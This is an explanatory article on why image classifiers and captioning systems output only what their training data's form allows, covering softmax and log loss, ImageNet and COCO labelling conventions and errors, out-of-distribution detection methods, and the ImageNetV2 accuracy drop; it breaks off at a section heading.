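# Why a learned predictor's outputs share the form of its training data, and how far image classifiers and captioning systems have stretched that form

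## Learning from examples, and three meanings of "same form"

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule from examples that come with answers. To build software that recognises cats, an engineer collects photographs, asks people to mark the ones with cats in them, and runs an algorithm that adjusts a mathematical function until its answers agree with the marks. She does not write down what a cat looks like. Image classifiers and systems that write captions for photographs are both built this way.

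The training procedure limits what a program can output. A program that learned from pictures labeled "cat" and "not cat" will never answer "a tabby asleep on a radiator", however clearly the picture shows one. We can summarize this by saying that a program's outputs take the same form as its training data, but "form" can mean three things here, and some limit the outputs more strictly than others.

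### The parts of a predictor

In 1957, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the Perceptron, a simple machine that learned from examples. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), its 400 photosensors read a 20-by-20-pixel image, which the machine sorted into one of two classes. It multiplied each pixel's value by a coefficient, added up the results, and answered 1 if the sum was positive and −1 if it was not. For example, 1 could stand for "triangle" and −1 for "square". Whenever the machine misclassified a training image, it corrected the coefficients a little.

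The input space, X, is the set of all inputs the machine could receive, here every possible 20-by-20 image. The output space, Y, is the set of all outputs it can give, here 1 and −1. A training pair (x, y) consists of an input and its correct output, and the training set is a list of such pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). Learning produces a function f from X to Y. Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, calls this function a predictor, a term that fits anything from the Perceptron to a captioning system.

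A function from X to Y assigns a member of Y to every member of X, including images that have nothing to do with triangles or squares. Given an image of a shoe, the Perceptron outputs "triangle" or "square", because Y does not include "neither".

To improve a predictor, the training algorithm measures how bad each answer is with a loss function, which takes the predicted output and the correct output and returns a number that is zero or greater. The simplest, 0-1 loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so 4 mistakes on 100 training pictures give an average loss of 0.04. In general, the average loss is (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), and training searches for an f that makes it small. (Modern image classifiers mostly train on a smoother penalty, log loss, applied to probabilities from a function called softmax.) Both inputs to the loss are members of Y. The loss is undefined for an answer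 outside Y, so training can neither reward nor punish such an answer.

A low average loss on the training pairs proves little by itself. A program could store the 100 pictures in a table with their answers and have a training loss of zero, but have no answer for picture 101. LORIA's *Supervised Learning*, an introductory page from a French computer science laboratory, compares this to a student who memorises the solutions to every exercise in a course and then fails the exam. So researchers keep back a test set of pairs not used in training and report the loss or accuracy on that. If the Perceptron gets 9 of 50 test pictures wrong, its test loss is 0.18, and the difference between that and its training loss of 0.04 estimates what Hardt and Recht call the generalisation gap. A small gap is not enough either, because, as they point out, a predictor that always outputs 0 generalises perfectly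 and is almost always useless.

The same-distribution assumption is that the training pictures, the test pictures and the pictures seen in later use all come from one source. The test score is a guide to later use only if this assumption holds. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a predictor was trained on and the one it is used on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from practice, including tumour detectors trained on tissue slides from some hospitals and used on slides from another, and animal classifiers used on pictures from new camera traps.

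### ImageNet-1k and COCO Captions

Much of what researchers know about these limits in vision comes from two collections of photographs. ImageNet, which dates from 2009, sorts images by the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database that arranges words in a hierarchy. ImageNet-1k is the subset that the organisers of an annual recognition contest settled on in 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images (exactly 50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The classes include tools, foods, lakesides and 120 breeds of dog, and each image is labelled with one class.

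The organisers never released the labels of the 100,000 test images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) explains that researchers therefore normally use the 50,000-image validation set as their test set, so "ImageNet accuracy" almost always means accuracy on those photographs. The usual figure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images on which the predictor's highest-ranked label matches the official one. According to Volkov, Kisel and colleagues' *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), it remains the most commonly reported number in visual recognition.

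COCO Captions pairs images with sentences instead of the labels used in ImageNet. For *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), Chen, Fang and colleagues used photographs from the COCO project, which had searched Flickr for pairs of 80 object categories, along with types of scene, to find pictures of several objects in their natural surroundings. Paid online workers wrote five captions for each image, giving 413,915 captions for 82,783 training images and 202,520 for 40,504 validation images. *From Show to Tell* (2021), a survey of the field, names COCO as the most commonly used captioning dataset. Most captioning studies combine the two sets of images, then use 5,000 for validation, 5,000 for testing and the rest for training.

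A captioning system builds its output from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. People choose the list of tokens before training. For example, *Image Captioning with Object Detection and Localization* (2017) replaces every word that occurs fewer than five times in the captions with a single "unknown" marker, leaving 10,020 distinct words.

### One photograph, annotated twice

One ImageNet validation photograph shows a desk, and its official label is "monitor". Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, asked people to judge a range of candidate labels for the same picture and ended up with seven valid ones: monitor, desktop computer, computer keyboard, mouse, desk, lamp and studio couch. Now imagine that the picture goes to a COCO worker. She might write, "A desk with a computer, a keyboard and a lamp near a couch." (The sentence is invented, but it obeys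 COCO's rules.)

The most obvious difference between "monitor" and the sentence is their **output type**, or what kind of thing each one is. An ImageNet annotation is one item from a list of 1,000, while a COCO annotation is a string of words with no fixed length. A predictor can also output a list of numbers. Many vision systems produce an embedding, which is a vector that represents an image, a word or a sentence and lies close to the vectors of related things.

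**Output distribution** is how often each output goes with each kind of input in the training data. Two datasets can have the same output type but completely different output distributions. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures each for "pickelhaube", the German spiked helmet, and "T-shirt", although T-shirts are far more common in everyday life. For captions, Chen and colleagues estimated the probability that an annotator uses a particular word when the thing it describes is in the picture. The probability is high for "elephant", because people who see an elephant mention it and have no other word for it. It is low for "bright", because annotators use the word inconsistently. For the desk, the distribution includes how often pictures of this kind are labelled "monitor" and how often they are labelled "desktop computer".

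The **labelling convention** is the habits and instructions of the people who produced the outputs. Nothing in the desk picture singles out the monitor, and its label is most likely "monitor" because somebody had searched for monitors. ImageNet's builders collected candidate images by typing class names into search engines. For the dog called a whippet, they also tried "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers then looked at the results for one class at a time and ticked the pictures that contained it. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, stress that these workers never chose between classes and did not know what the other classes were. Each photograph already had a label from the search, which a worker could only accept or reject.

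COCO's convention is a list of rules for the workers who wrote its captions. They had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words. They could not start a caption with "There is", give people proper names, mention unimportant details, guess what someone might say, or describe what might have happened earlier or might happen later.

### Why the convention counts separately

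The convention overlaps with the output distribution, since annotators' habits show up as frequencies, but the two have different causes. A dataset with more offices and fewer beaches has a different output distribution even if the annotators work exactly as before. A change of instructions also alters the outputs, even when the photographs stay the same. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* by applying the instructions behind two other datasets, LLaVA and PixMo, to images from COCO. The new descriptions had two to three times as many instances of counting and of spatial language as descriptions written to COCO's instructions. The photographs were the same and the output type was still a string of words, so the difference came from the instructions.

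Kamath and colleagues also estimated how rare some kinds of statement are in COCO's existing captions. About 10.4% of captions actually count something, 3.7% place one thing relative to another, and roughly 0.1% contain a negation. Roughly 0.1% also describe before and after, which is unsurprising because the captioning rules forbid describing the past or the future.

Predictors pick up conventions of this kind, including ones that nobody meant to teach. Beyer and colleagues looked at ImageNet classes whose pictures usually also show objects from other classes. Of the "desktop computer" images, 87% also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. A predictor that recognised everything in the picture and then named one valid label at random would match the official label 29.9% of the time. Two strong classifiers of the day matched it 71.1% of the time, so they had learned something about which of several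 correct labels ImageNet's procedure tends to record.

Tsipras and colleagues found the same effect with a different method. In a sample of 10,000 validation images, 2,156 contained objects from more than one class, and in 650 of those most annotators chose a main object that didn't match the official label. Classifiers still predicted the official label on such images much better than a random choice among the objects would. For example, pictures labelled "pickelhaube" often contain a more prominent "military uniform". A classifier can do well on ImageNet by learning that uniforms appear in pickelhaube pictures far more often than pickelhauben appear in uniform pictures, but this strategy is doubtful elsewhere.

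The share of ImageNet that depends on convention in this way is hard to measure, because the count itself depends on a convention about how hard to look for objects. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of images had several valid labels, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in the earlier relabelling efforts they review. They attribute the difference to having at first labelled every object they could find, even those only a few dozen pixels across. They stopped when they noticed that the result depended on how hard each annotator chose to look.

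Estimates of plain error differ even more. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels, a precision of 99.7%. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set, which came from the same pool, and judged about 12% of the labels incorrect, including the 3.8% of images that show none of the 1,000 classes. Some of the gap is probably because the teams asked different questions. A feather boa can pass for a "quill" if no other label is offered, and Beyer and colleagues found an image that had been mislabelled this way. The 12% figure is the better guide to how often the official label is the right one of the 1,000.

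### What is fixed and what is only likely

For any vision system, we can therefore ask which of output type, output distribution and labelling convention its design fixes, which training only encourages, and which someone could relax. The Perceptron suggests that design fixes the output type, since it could give only two answers no matter how much it was trained.

The same fact restricts a captioning system much less. A vocabulary of 10,020 words allows about 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words, and annotators have written almost none of them. The output type allows a predictor trained on COCO to produce "There is no lamp on this desk", but very little in its training would lead it to do so. The sentence has a forbidden opening, is one word short of the minimum, and contains a negation, which COCO's annotators hardly ever wrote.

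## How an ImageNet classifier's output layer and loss fix what it can say

An ImageNet classifier is much closer to the Perceptron than to a captioning system. It has a fixed set of 1,000 possible outputs instead of the Perceptron's two, and training only changes how it distributes its confidence over those 1,000 names. The usual loss is lowest when that confidence is proportional to how often annotators used each name.

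### From pixels to probabilities

Suppose someone gives a classifier a photo of a portable computer on a kitchen table. A neural network turns the pixels into a list of numbers, turns that list into another, and so on through many layers. The numbers in the last list before the output, often one or two thousand of them, are called features. For each class, the output layer has one weight per feature. To score "laptop", it multiplies each feature by its "laptop" weight, then adds up the results and a constant. This is the Perceptron's calculation applied to features instead of pixels, and the layer does it for each of the 1,000 classes.

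A score can be any number, positive or negative. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z₁ to z₁₀₀₀ are the scores, the probability of class k is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₀₀₀)).

Exponentials are always positive, and dividing each by their sum makes the probabilities add up to one. With only three classes, the kitchen photograph might score 2 for "notebook computer", 1 for "laptop" and 0 for "desk". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A picture of a giraffe matches none of the three classes, and all its scores are low.

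| Class | Computer: score | Computer: probability | Giraffe: score | Giraffe: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| notebook computer | 2 | 0.67 | −3 | 0.67 |
| laptop | 1 | 0.24 | −4 | 0.24 |
| desk | 0 | 0.09 | −5 | 0.09 |

The probabilities are identical. Subtracting 5 from every score divides each exponential by about 148 and divides their sum by the same number, so the change cancels. Softmax keeps the differences between scores and discards their general level, which in this case was the only sign that the giraffe was a poor match for everything. The classifier calls it a notebook computer, with a probability of 67%. (These scores are invented, and a real classifier might give the giraffe higher ones.)

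### Log loss and label frequencies

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the official label. For the kitchen photograph, the loss is about 0.4 if that label is "notebook computer" and about 1.4 if it is "laptop". The loss would be zero only if the classifier gave the official label a probability of one.

ImageNet really does have separate classes for "notebook computer" and "laptop", although people now use the two words interchangeably. Imagine 100 training photographs so alike that the classifier gives the same output for all of them. The official label is "notebook computer" for 70 and "laptop" for 30. If the classifier gives probability p to "notebook computer" and 1 − p to "laptop", its average loss is

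−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The slope of this curve is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.7, where the loss is lowest at 0.61. The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.76 at p = 0.9. Complete certainty gives the worst loss, because the loss on the 30 "laptop" pictures grows without limit as p approaches one.

The result holds for any number of classes. Let fₖ be the share of the similar images whose label is class k, so that the average loss is −Σ fₖ ln pₖ. This exceeds the loss at pₖ = fₖ by −Σ fₖ ln(pₖ/fₖ), where the sum runs over the classes that occur. Since ln t is never greater than t − 1, the sum Σ fₖ ln(pₖ/fₖ) is at most Σ (pₖ − fₖ), which is at most zero. Therefore no output has a lower loss than the label frequencies.

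So the 0.7 is an estimate of how often annotators label such a picture "notebook computer". It does not measure how much the object looks like a notebook. If the labels of the same 100 photographs had split 40 to 60, the best output would have been 0.4 and 0.6, and the classifier's first answer would have changed to "laptop" without a change in any pixel. (A network that memorises each photograph's label can get below 0.61, but only on the training set.)

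Training approaches these outputs in small steps. Each step depends on the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as a score rises. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) gives the gradient as pₖ − qₖ, where the target qₖ is 1 for the official label and 0 for every other class. For the kitchen photograph labeled "notebook computer", the gradients are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. Training moves each score against its gradient, which raises the score of the official label and lowers all the others, as *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) also derives.

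Suppose an engineer adds a 1,001st class, "none of these", but has no pictures for it. Its target is 0 on every training image, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its score equals its predicted probability, which softmax keeps above zero. Every training step therefore lowers its score. After a million images, the class is still in the output space, but the classifier will almost never predict it.

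With targets of 0 and 1, the loss on a single image reaches zero only if the official label's score is infinitely far above the rest, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Label smoothing softens the targets to limit this. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) describes a version in which the official label's target is 1 − α + α/K and every other class's target is α/K, where K is the number of classes and α is a small number that the engineer picks. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.9001 and 0.0001. They still add up to one over the same 1,000 names, so the classifier still can't give a label outside that list.

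### How labelling faults enter the loss

ImageNet has real pairs of this kind, though the 70–30 split was invented. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, point out that WordNet's definition of a notebook, "a small compact portable computer", also covers every laptop. They tested the training images of both classes with OpenCLIP, a system that matches pictures with class names and was not trained on ImageNet's labels. It matched 44.6% of the images labeled "laptop" to "notebook computer" and only 35.8% to "laptop". ImageNet also has both "sunglasses" and "sunglass". WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires, but the pictures in both classes show sunglasses.

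Some classes include others or are parts of them. An "African elephant" is also a "tusker", a "bathtub" is also a "tub", and nearly every "sports car" has a "car wheel".

Labeling errors affect the loss in the same way as synonyms. A "tiger cat" should be a striped domestic cat, but OpenCLIP classified 23.8% of the training images in that class as tigers, and Kisel and colleagues accept this as an estimate of the true share. If both classes have about 1,300 training images, then about 1,300 tigers are labeled "tiger" and about 310 are labeled "tiger cat". The loss on a typical tiger is then lowest when the classifier gives "tiger" a probability of about 0.8 and "tiger cat" about 0.2, so the probability it gives the wrong label roughly matches how often tigers have that label in the dataset.

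When a picture shows several objects, training with only one label per picture penalises correct answers. In the desk photograph, "monitor" has a target of 1. The other six valid labels, including "computer keyboard" and "lamp", have a target of 0, the same as "zebra". Tsipras and colleagues note that ImageNet's workers were instructed to ignore other objects when they checked a label. The probability for "computer keyboard" therefore estimates the chance that it is the official label, which can be small even when a keyboard fills half the picture.

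Estimates from the relabelling efforts of the share of images with several valid labels range from 11% to 33%. Estimates of the share with incorrect labels also vary. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, cite an estimate of about 6% from Northcutt and colleagues, half of Volkov and colleagues' 12%. ImageNetV2, a test set that another team later collected by nearly the same procedure, has similar faults.

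The corrections are not fully reliable either. When Kisel and colleagues compared the earlier relabelling studies, they found that 57.2% of the validation images had been checked by more than one study, but that the studies agreed on the labels for only 33% of the set. Volkov and colleagues' figure of 3.8% for images that show none of the 1,000 classes also looks too high. Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined 2,597 images that the relabelling had left without a class, using reverse image search and a language model. They identified an object outside the list in 655, found a listed object in 962, and could not settle the other 980. The 655 images make up 1.3% of the validation set, and adding every unsettled image would raise the share to only 3.3%.

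Correcting ImageNet's labels raises scores least for classifiers trained on them. Volkov and colleagues found that the accuracy of EVA-02, a strong classifier of this kind, rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%, while that of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that answers in text, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. On the 2,763 images whose single valid label contradicts the official one, EVA-02 scored 35.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 46.1%, although EVA-02 is far ahead on the rest. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) had shown the same pattern with a partial relabelling of 625 classes. This pattern is what one would expect if EVA-02 had learned ImageNet's classes along with the faults in its labels.

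### Rejecting answers with low confidence

The simplest way to add a "none of these" option to a classifier is to discard its prediction when its confidence is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) rejects an image when its highest softmax probability falls below a threshold. The method needs no extra training.

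The probabilities are a poor guide to confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier they had trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponentials in softmax, which turn a small lead in score into a large lead in probability. But real digits usually got higher probabilities than noise, so a threshold could still separate the two fairly well.

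The usual measure of this separation is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen known image gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen unknown one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's method reached 90% at telling digits from noise. With a classifier of small photographs in ten classes, it reached 95% at telling such photographs from pictures of scenes.

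A confidence threshold does worse on a dataset like ImageNet. The best output for the kitchen photograph is 0.7 for one label and 0.3 for another, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject it even though both labels fit the object. The giraffe, which has no label, would pass if one class had a somewhat larger lead. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trace such errors to confusing doubt about which listed label is right with doubt about whether any of them is.

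They compared ImageNet pictures that have several valid labels with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of classes outside the list, and the AUROC for telling the two sets apart was only around 60%. Across 14 models, thresholds that accepted 95% of known images also accepted, on average, over 60% of unknown ones. That average includes detectors that use the raw scores instead of the probabilities. Such a detector would have rejected the giraffe, whose best score was −3 against the computer's 2, but real unknown objects often score highly.

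### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, an early method for open-set recognition, in which a system has to classify images of known classes and reject the rest. OpenMax gives "none of these" its own score instead of relying on low confidence in the known classes, as a threshold does. It leaves the trained network as it is and changes only the step from scores to probabilities.

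To prepare, OpenMax takes the training images that the network classified correctly and averages their score lists for each class. The average for "hammerhead shark", for example, has high scores for other sharks and for whales, and low ones for baseballs. OpenMax then measures how far each image's score list is from its class average. For each class, it fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The fitted distribution is used to calculate how likely a new image at a given distance is to be an outlier.

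When a new image arrives, OpenMax takes the ten classes with the highest scores and reduces each score by an amount that depends on the image's distance from that class's average. It adds the amounts removed to the score of an extra class, "unknown". If "hammerhead shark" has a score of 10 and OpenMax removes 40%, the class keeps 6 and "unknown" gains 4. Softmax then converts the 1,001 scores into probabilities. The system rejects the image if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is below a threshold. Log loss never lowers the "unknown" score, because that score does not exist during training.

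Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 ImageNet validation images, 15,000 images from classes that ImageNet's organisers had dropped from an earlier contest, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns designed to get a confident answer from a network although people see nothing in them. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with the best threshold (4.3% of the test set) and 9,847 more than softmax alone (12.3%). However, half of the unknown images were artificial, and OpenMax was particularly good at rejecting those.

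OpenMax does much less well with close relatives of known classes. An unlisted species of shark produces nearly the same pattern of scores as a listed one, and Bendale and Boult say that the system will probably accept it. OpenMax also tends to reject images of known classes that contain several objects. One validation image, labelled "agama" (a kind of lizard), shows an agama and a jeep. OpenMax rejected the whole image but recognised both when it processed them as separate crops.

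### Distances between features

Researchers now often treat the problem as part of out-of-distribution detection, which also covers changes in how pictures look, such as blur. Many detectors, like OpenMax, are added to a classifier after it is trained. A common type uses the classifier's features instead of its scores. It averages the features of each class's training images and measures how far a new image's features are from the nearest average. The usual measure, Mahalanobis distance, gives less weight to directions in which the training images' features vary a lot.

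Detecting unknown objects from a network's features fails when those features leave out whatever makes the objects different. Log loss encourages a network to learn only features that separate the listed classes from one another. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs as unknown with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

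Larger networks trained on more varied pictures do have many of the missing features, and the bigger difficulty with these networks is knowing which features matter. To find the limit for any method of this type, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier directly on the features of known and unknown images. A real detector could not be trained this way because its designers do not know the unknowns in advance. With the largest network, the classifier still fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, and ordinary detectors did considerably worse on the same features. Much of the gap closed when Li and colleagues chose which feature directions the detector used, but the best directions for one set of unknown images were often bad for another.

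### Training on examples of the unknown

The gradient lowered the score of the empty "none of these" class because its target was always 0. A more direct remedy would be to train the class on pictures of its own. Li and colleagues tried this with a network that had to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

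Another approach, outlier exposure, keeps the original list of classes and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over them when given an unknown image. This improved detection on most of Li and colleagues' tests with new classes. But in their experiment it also reduced the network's accuracy on known objects in unfamiliar conditions by over 10%.

A detector fitted on unknown images may also learn to recognise which dataset they came from. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted detectors to the features of ImageNet classifiers using several sets of unknown images. The detectors' average AUROC was 98.91% on other images from the same sets, but 91.65% when an entire set was held out for testing. A formula with no fitting reached 89.13%, so about three quarters of the detectors' apparent gain over it was specific to the sets used in fitting. For classifiers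 of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the fitted detectors fell from 94.51% to 74.70%, below the formula's 80.84%. The only safe form of fitting was to choose a single constant on a separate validation set.

### Unknown objects that resemble known ones

More accurate classifiers are not always better at detecting unknown images. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. They used eight sets of unknown images. Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the standard version, and declined slightly beyond that. Some of the methods that raise accuracy, such as blending training pictures together, also narrow the range of the top scores, so that known and unknown images overlap more. No detector was the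 best for every network.

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, report that even recent detectors accept unknown objects with high confidence when they are close to a known class, and that stronger networks can make this worse. They reduced these errors by checking each image against evidence specific to the class the network predicted.

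The 655 images that Rozumnyi and colleagues found inside ImageNet are a hard test of this kind. More than half show something closely related to the official label, such as a different breed or a very similar instrument. The table shows results for EVA-02 with the best of 21 detectors for each set, at a threshold that accepts 95% of known images.

| Unknown images | Number | Share accepted as known |
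|---|---|---|
| Plants (from iNaturalist) | 10,000 | 1.2% |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% |
| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

The best result for any of the study's eight classifiers was little better, at 64.4%. Rozumnyi and colleagues suggest that the older sets are easier partly because their pictures come from other sources, so a detector can pick up on differences unrelated to the objects. The new images went through ImageNet's own collection process. But they were included because they had misled ImageNet's workers, so 65% is far too pessimistic for an unknown object picked at random.

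Rozumnyi and colleagues also tried systems that, like OpenCLIP, compare an image with class names. These systems can also compare the image with a second list of names outside those classes, and reject it if it matches the outside names better. When the outside names came from a language model and WordNet, the best system accepted 51.2% of the 655 images. When they were the 522 correct names, which no user would have in advance, it accepted 6.0%.

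## What the same-distribution assumption guarantees, and what is lost when it fails

The best ImageNet classifiers of 2018 had a top-1 accuracy of about 83% on a set of 50,000 photographs. Those photographs already have labels, so the score is useful only if it also indicates how accurate the classifiers would be on other photographs. Under the same-distribution assumption it does, with a margin of error we can calculate.

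### From a test score to a guarantee

Under the same-distribution assumption, every pair (x, y) in training, testing and later use is an independent draw from a single probability distribution D. Nobody can write D down for photographs. D covers how often each kind of picture occurs and how often each label goes with it, so it includes both the output distribution and the annotators' habits.

The true error of a predictor f, written L_D(f), is the probability that f(x) differs from y on a new pair from D. The test error, L_S(f), is the share of mistakes on a test set S of n pairs. If f was fixed before anyone looked at the test set, each test picture is like the toss of a coin that lands on "mistake" with probability L_D(f). Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits how far the share of mistakes can stray from that probability:

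P(|L_S(f) − L_D(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) = √(3.69 / 2n).

With n = 50,000, ε is √(3.69/100,000), or 0.0061. A classifier that scores 83% on ImageNet's validation set has, with 95% confidence, a true accuracy between about 82.4% and 83.6%. Quadrupling the number of test pictures halves the margin. For the Perceptron that got 9 of 50 test pictures wrong, the margin is 19 points, so its true error could be anything from 0 to 37%.

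The formula does not depend on the size of the images, the number of classes or the design of the network, but it holds only if nobody used the test pictures to choose f. If researchers fix 1,000 classifiers in advance and test them all, the 2 in the formula becomes 2,000, and the margin that covers all of them at once is still only 1.0 points. But by 2018 researchers had spent years designing new classifiers knowing how earlier ones had scored on the same validation photographs. Their choices could have come to fit the quirks of those 50,000 photographs, a problem called adaptive overfitting.

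### Collecting ImageNet again

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked the validation scores by building a new test set, ImageNetV2, following the process used for ImageNet's validation set as closely as they could. They took candidate photographs from Flickr, uploaded in about the same years as ImageNet's, and hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers judged one class at a time, as ImageNet's had, and ticked the pictures that showed it in grids of 48. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency.

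The grids also contained some of the original validation photographs, so the team could compare the two sets. For each class, they chose ten new photographs with a distribution of selection frequencies similar to that of the originals. For example, if 40% of the "whippet" photographs in the validation set had frequencies between 0.6 and 0.8, so did four of the ten new ones. They then removed wrongly labelled photographs by hand. The finished set has 10,000 photographs.

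Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test set. The classifier with the highest original score went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a network from 2012, went from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues estimated that the loss equals about five years of progress in the field. Hoeffding's inequality gives margins of 0.6 points for the old test set and 1.4 for the new one, so chance can't explain the drop.

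To look for the cause, they split the difference between the old test error and the new one into three parts, where D′ is the distribution behind the new test set S′:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The first part comes from adaptive overfitting, the second from a change of distribution, and the third from sampling error, which is small. Each extra point of accuracy on the old photographs went with 1.11 extra points on the new ones, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. If adaptive overfitting were the main cause, recent classifiers should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones, because researchers had spent more years tuning on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution had probably changed, although they could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every classifier's accuracy by about the same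 amount.

They also built two other test sets from the same candidates, with different rules for choosing photographs.

| Rule for choosing ten photographs per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original validation set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take only frequencies of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

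All three sets consist of correctly labelled Flickr photographs, yet the choice of rule moves the average score by 14 points.

### How much of the drop comes from the matching

The first row of the table is puzzling because the original validation photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so by this measure the matched set should have been slightly easier. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the two sets never matched, because ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how clear a picture is.

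They explain the problem with two piles of coins. Every coin in the first pile always lands heads, while the coins in the second are fair. To find coins in the second pile that match the first, someone flips each one ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. Their records match those of the first pile, but they will land heads only half the time in future flips. The Flickr candidates were like the second pile. Many were unclear, and some of those got a high selection frequency by luck. The original photographs had already passed ImageNet's selection, so fewer of them owed their frequency to luck.

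The size of this effect depends on the number of workers per picture. In one version of Engstrom and colleagues' simplified model, with n workers per picture, the share of the new test set that has the intended distribution is n/(n + 4), and the rest resembles the unfiltered candidates. That share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with forty.

They then showed each picture in both sets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the originals and 80.7% for the ImageNetV2 photographs. They estimated how classifiers would score on ImageNetV2 if its photographs had the same true selection frequencies as the originals. Using the new measurements alone reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 5.7. Their preferred estimate, which also models the noise that remains with 40 workers, is 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

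That last figure depends on the model they fitted, but the effect also appears in Recht and colleagues' data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with only five of the original workers per picture, the drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise is responsible.

The correction attributes most of the classifiers' drop of about 12 points in accuracy on ImageNetV2 to photographs that people also find less clear. The drop remains, and a user whose pictures resembled ImageNetV2 would see the same loss. The correction also weakens one argument against adaptive overfitting, because the gain on the new set for each point gained on the old one falls from over 1.1 to 1.01 ± 0.09.

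Some of the drop may also come from scoring each photograph against a single label. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) compared 315 classifiers on both test sets in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. They counted several valid labels for about 48% of ImageNetV2's photographs and about 16% of the originals. Top-1 accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points. The drop shrank to between 0 and 11 points when they accepted any valid label, and to between 0 and 6 when they compared each classifier's top few predictions with the full set of valid labels.

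However, the extra labels for the two sets came from different annotation projects. One team checked 1,000 pictures from each set and found several valid labels in 30.0% of the originals and 34.4% of the new ones. As in Volkov and colleagues' relabelling, the counts may depend on how carefully each annotator looked. Accepting more labels makes a test easier, so uneven labelling would make the drop look too small.

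The dates of the photographs may also matter. All of ImageNet's are from before 2012, while some of ImageNetV2's are from 2012 to 2014. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) offers this explanation only as a conjecture.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

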